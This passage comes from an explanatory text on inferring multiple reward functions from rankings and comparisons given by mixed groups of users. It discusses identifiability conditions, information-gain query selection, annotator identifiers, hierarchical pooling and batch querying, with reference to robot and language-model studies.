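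The 2022 result depends on people making mistakes exactly as the logistic model predicts. Suppose 70% of users have a weight of +2 on speed and 30% have −2. The share of answers favouring the faster clip would be the same, whatever the difference in speed, if all users had a weight of +2 but pressed the wrong button 30% of the time. A robot that assumes logistic mistakes would find two groups in the second case, even though there is only one. Rankings help here too, because someone who wants a slow robot would tend to reverse the whole order of six clips, while random mistakes would jumble it.

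In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved that without an assumption about the form of people's mistakes, anonymous answers to a question reveal only the overall balance between the two clips, not whether a split comes from lasting disagreement, random mistakes or a lack of any preference. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes similar work on language models by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue for richer feedback than pairwise comparisons when groups of users differ.

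### How many clips do people have to rank?

Myers and colleagues give a condition under which rankings of K clips are enough to recover M reward functions:

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

To apply it, subtract 2 from K, halve the result, round down and take the factorial.

| Clips per ranking (K) | ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋ | Reward functions covered (M) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1! = 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2! = 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 3! = 6 |

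Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) proved the condition in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* for people ranking a fixed list of at least six items. Myers and colleagues extended it to a robot that picks K clips at a time from a larger stock. They argue that if two different mixtures always produced the same rankings, some set of K clips would have different rewards under the two mixtures but the same rankings, which the original theorem rules out.

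The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For K = 4 it guarantees recovery of only one reward function, too few for a mixed group, but Zhao and colleagues also proved that rankings of four items can recover two. A designer who expects two groups could therefore ask people to rank four clips instead of six, although each ranking would carry less information.

Like the result for pairs, the condition allows rare exceptions. With eight clips it covers six reward functions, but Zhao and colleagues proved that exceptions exist with five or more. The theorem covers almost all possible lists of rewards for the K clips, but a weighted sum of two features can produce only a tiny fraction of those lists, so a robot with few features might be an exception. This is probably harmless, since fewer features also mean fewer unknowns, but the theorem doesn't prove it. With two groups, there are no exceptions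 if people rank four or more clips.

All these results assume unlimited rankings, so we can infer little from them about what a robot can learn from fifteen. In one simulation, Myers and colleagues used rankings of six clips to learn five reward functions, which is more than the condition covers. Their method still predicted new rankings much better than the alternatives and recovered the weights more accurately.

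### How much does choosing the questions help?

The robot can choose its ranking queries by information gain, as it does with pairs. The uncertainty now covers each group's weights and its share of the mix, and a ranking of six clips has 720 possible answers, compared with two for a pair. Myers and colleagues estimate the information gain from 100 samples of the robot's belief and use simulated annealing to search for a good set of six clips.

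They first tested this on 75 pairs of simulated users, with M = 2 and K = 6. The robot chose from 1,000 clips in LunarLander and from 351 recordings on Fetch, the real arm with the banana, which varied in shelf, speed, grip and placement. To predict new rankings equally well, information gain needed about 35% less data than random queries in LunarLander and 25% less on Fetch. In LunarLander, volume removal did worse than random queries, and information gain needed about 60% less data than volume removal.

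The advantage of information gain was less clear when the researchers measured how close the learned weights were to the true ones. It was significant in LunarLander but not on Fetch, perhaps because the Fetch clips were few and simple. Myers and colleagues also trained simulated landers on the learned rewards, and the landers trained on rewards learned with information gain landed better by the users' own standards.

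They then ran two online studies with people. Each participant or pair answered 15 ranking queries chosen by information gain and 15 chosen at random, in mixed order, then ranked ten more sets of clips to test the predictions.

| Task | Participants | Where the two rewards came from | Data saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 24 people | Two instructions, alternating at random | About 35% |
| Fetch | 26 people in 13 pairs | Two people's own preferences | About 10% |

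In LunarLander, nine or ten carefully chosen rankings were as useful as 15 random ones. With the Fetch robot, careful choice helped mainly at the start, and careful and random choice predicted about equally well after 15 rankings. The Fetch study is the better guide to real groups because people followed their own tastes, and careful choice saved one or two rankings out of 15 there.

### Choosing M and collecting the rankings

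The designer has to choose M, the number of reward functions, before learning starts, but may not know how many kinds of user there are. Myers and colleagues suggest fitting the model with several values of M and comparing the results. In their simulation with five reward functions, models with three or seven did not do significantly worse, so a rough guess may be good enough for predicting answers. But when models with the wrong M do about as well as the right one, it is harder to tell how many groups there are.

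A program can also estimate how many groups there are. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) describes a statistical model that does this for panels of reviewers, who both rank and score proposals. At the same time, it estimates the groups' sizes, their preferences and how much the members of each group agree.

The same work notes that rankings put a high cognitive load on judges. Ranking six clips through pairwise comparisons can take ten comparisons even with the most efficient sorting method, and ranking eight can take 16. At 15 seconds each, ten comparisons take 2.5 minutes, so 15 rankings would take almost 40 minutes. In the studies by Myers and colleagues, people repeatedly picked their favourite from the remaining clips, which needs only five decisions but requires keeping six clips in mind.

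People may not need to give full rankings. Zhao and Xia proved that two groups can also be separated if people only choose their favourite from sets of two, three and four items. The robot needs answers for all three set sizes, but they can come from different people. Choosing a favourite would be easier than ranking, but each answer carries less information, so the robot would need more answers.

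### Do annotator identifiers remove the difficulty?

If the robot records who gave each answer, pairwise comparisons can provide much of the information that rankings do. In the shelf example, people who prefer the top shelf to the middle one also prefer the middle one to the bottom one in set A, but prefer the bottom one to the middle one in set B. Two linked answers from each of several people are therefore enough to tell these sets apart.

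Identifiers also let researchers distinguish opposed groups from users who answer inconsistently, by asking the same person the same question twice. Suppose 70% of answers favour clip A. If 70% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, two different people disagree 42% of the time, but nobody contradicts their own earlier answer. If instead everyone chooses A at random 70% of the time, two different people still disagree 42% of the time, and people also contradict themselves 42% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues proved that subtracting the rate at which people contradict themselves from the rate at which they disagree with each other directly measures lasting disagreement.

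Repeating a question still doesn't show whether someone who keeps changing their answer is careless or has no preference. To tell these apart, Saravanan and colleagues add a third option, declining to choose. In simulations, a program had to decide whether to average out mistakes, personalise or ask for more information. It did little better than guessing with anonymous forced choices alone, and became reliable only with both repeated answers and the third option.

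Those simulations used 512 anonymous answers to every question, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with the third option. A robot that asks 150 different questions once each has far less data on each question, so it would have to combine evidence across questions, using the features to judge which are alike.

Knowing who gave each answer helps less when one person has several rewards. Myers and colleagues describe a normally timid driver who drives aggressively when in a hurry. In their LunarLander study, an extreme case, the instruction could change from one query to the next, so grouping answers by person would not have separated the two tasks. Linking answers given in the same session or situation may be safer than assuming that a person always wants the same thing.

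Research on language models also suggests that a little information about who gave each answer helps, but has limits. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) studied how to train one model for several types of user. It found that linking each comparison to one other comparison by the same person was enough to improve the standard method with an approximate correction. But even if every type of user answers every question, any method that trains the model directly on the answers and reliably finds the best compromise has to ignore all the questions on which the types disagree. Learning separate rewards first avoids this problem, but requires more training and storage.

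### Learning a reward for each person

Learning a separate set of weights for each person is the simplest way to use identifiers. In the batch studies, this took about 70 answers per person for driving and about 100 for throwing. This method works even when people want different things, but Myers and colleagues object to it because nobody benefits from anyone else's answers.

Other methods share part of the model between people. In *One for All* (2022), each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever item is closer to it. Everyone shares the same rule for measuring distance, which the program also has to learn. With four features, that rule has ten unknown numbers and each ideal point has four. One person alone would have to provide at least 14 exact measurements, while ten people would have to provide only five each. Real answers reveal only which item is closer, so people have to answer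 more questions than this count suggests, but each person still needs to answer fewer questions to learn the shared rule as the group grows.

A latent-variable model does something similar with a neural network. Each person gets a short list of hidden numbers, z, and one shared network computes the reward from both the clip and z. The program infers z from the person's answers, so it can represent differences that nobody defined in advance. Poddar and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2024. Chhan and colleagues say it needs 7,500 preference pairs per user, which would take more than 31 hours at 15 seconds per answer. Collecting that many answers is realistic with simulated users, but not with a family teaching a robot at home.

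That figure doesn't show how many answers a new user would have to give once the shared network is trained. In few-shot adaptation, the robot keeps the shared part fixed and uses a few answers to learn only what is specific to the new user. Suppose the delivery robot has already learned that people are either hurried or cautious, and that both kinds are equally common. From one answer to a question with a large trade-off, ψ = (6, −6), it would put a new person in the right group 97% of the time. With the smaller trade-off ψ = (2, −2), it would be right about 92% of the time after five answers.

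Even when people don't fall into distinct groups, one person's answers can help the robot estimate another's weights. The hierarchical model assumes that everyone's weights scatter around a common centre. The robot can estimate that centre from the whole group and then move each person's estimate towards it, moving it less as that person gives more answers. The table uses the earlier example of ten people whose weights differ from the centre by τ = 0.2.

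| Answers so far | Typical error, own answers only | Typical error, pooled | Typical error, own answers and centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Many | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The combined estimate is better than the other two in both rows, so the robot doesn't have to decide when to stop pooling. But it needs a good estimate of how much people differ. If the group is split into two opposed camps, a mixture would fit better.

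The amounts of data are hard to compare because they come from such different settings.

| Method | Answers per person | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights for each person | About 70 to 100 | Ten people and two simulated robot tasks |
| Shared distance rule, ideal point for each person | At least 5 in a group of ten | A count of unknowns, assuming exact measurements |
| Shared network with hidden numbers for each person | 7,500 | Chhan and colleagues' figure for the 2024 method |
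| Known groups, new person | 1 to 5 | Calculation for the delivery robot |

Most of the difference comes from how much the robot has already learned. It can place someone in a known group from a few answers, but it first needs enough answers from other people to find the groups.

### What remains of the time saved?

People who want different things can still answer at the same time, but each answer is useful for fewer of them. Suppose that learning one set of weights takes 70 answers and ten people are available. The table leaves out the extra questions that batches need.

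| What the robot learns | Answers in total | Answers per person |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 70 | 7 |
| Two rewards, for groups of five | 140 | 14 |
| Ten separate rewards | 700 | 70 |

With two equal groups, the ten people finish five times as fast as one person teaching one reward, instead of ten times as fast. They also have to answer a few more questions so that the robot can work out which group each person belongs to. If the groups are unequal, the smaller one takes longer. In a split of seven to three, each of the three has to answer about 23 questions. Someone whose preferences match nobody else's gets no help from the group, except through whatever part of the model everyone shares.

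With the method that Myers and colleagues tested, people can't answer in parallel, because it chooses each ranking query after seeing the previous answer. Bıyık's thesis covers querying for mixed groups and batch querying in separate parts. Random rankings can all be sent out at once. In the LunarLander study, ten chosen rankings were about as good as 15 random ones. The chosen rankings would take ten rounds, while the random ones would take eight rounds if two people shared them and three if five people did. Even with two people, asking random questions in parallel could therefore be faster than asking chosen questions one at a time, though answering would take 50% more of people's time in total.

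A batch method for mixed groups could in principle get both benefits. If each answer comes from a different, randomly selected person, the formula for joint information gain still applies, with the groups' weights and shares in place of w. If one person answers several questions, the answers all depend on that person's group, so the robot has to score them as one combined answer. Three pairwise questions per person give eight possible combined answers, far fewer than the 720 possible orders of six clips.

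The rule against near copies would also have to change, because in a mixed group, several people's answers to the same question help show how large each subgroup is. A sensible batch might include the same two or three questions with large trade-offs for everyone, to sort people into subgroups, and then a few different questions for each person, to learn the weights.
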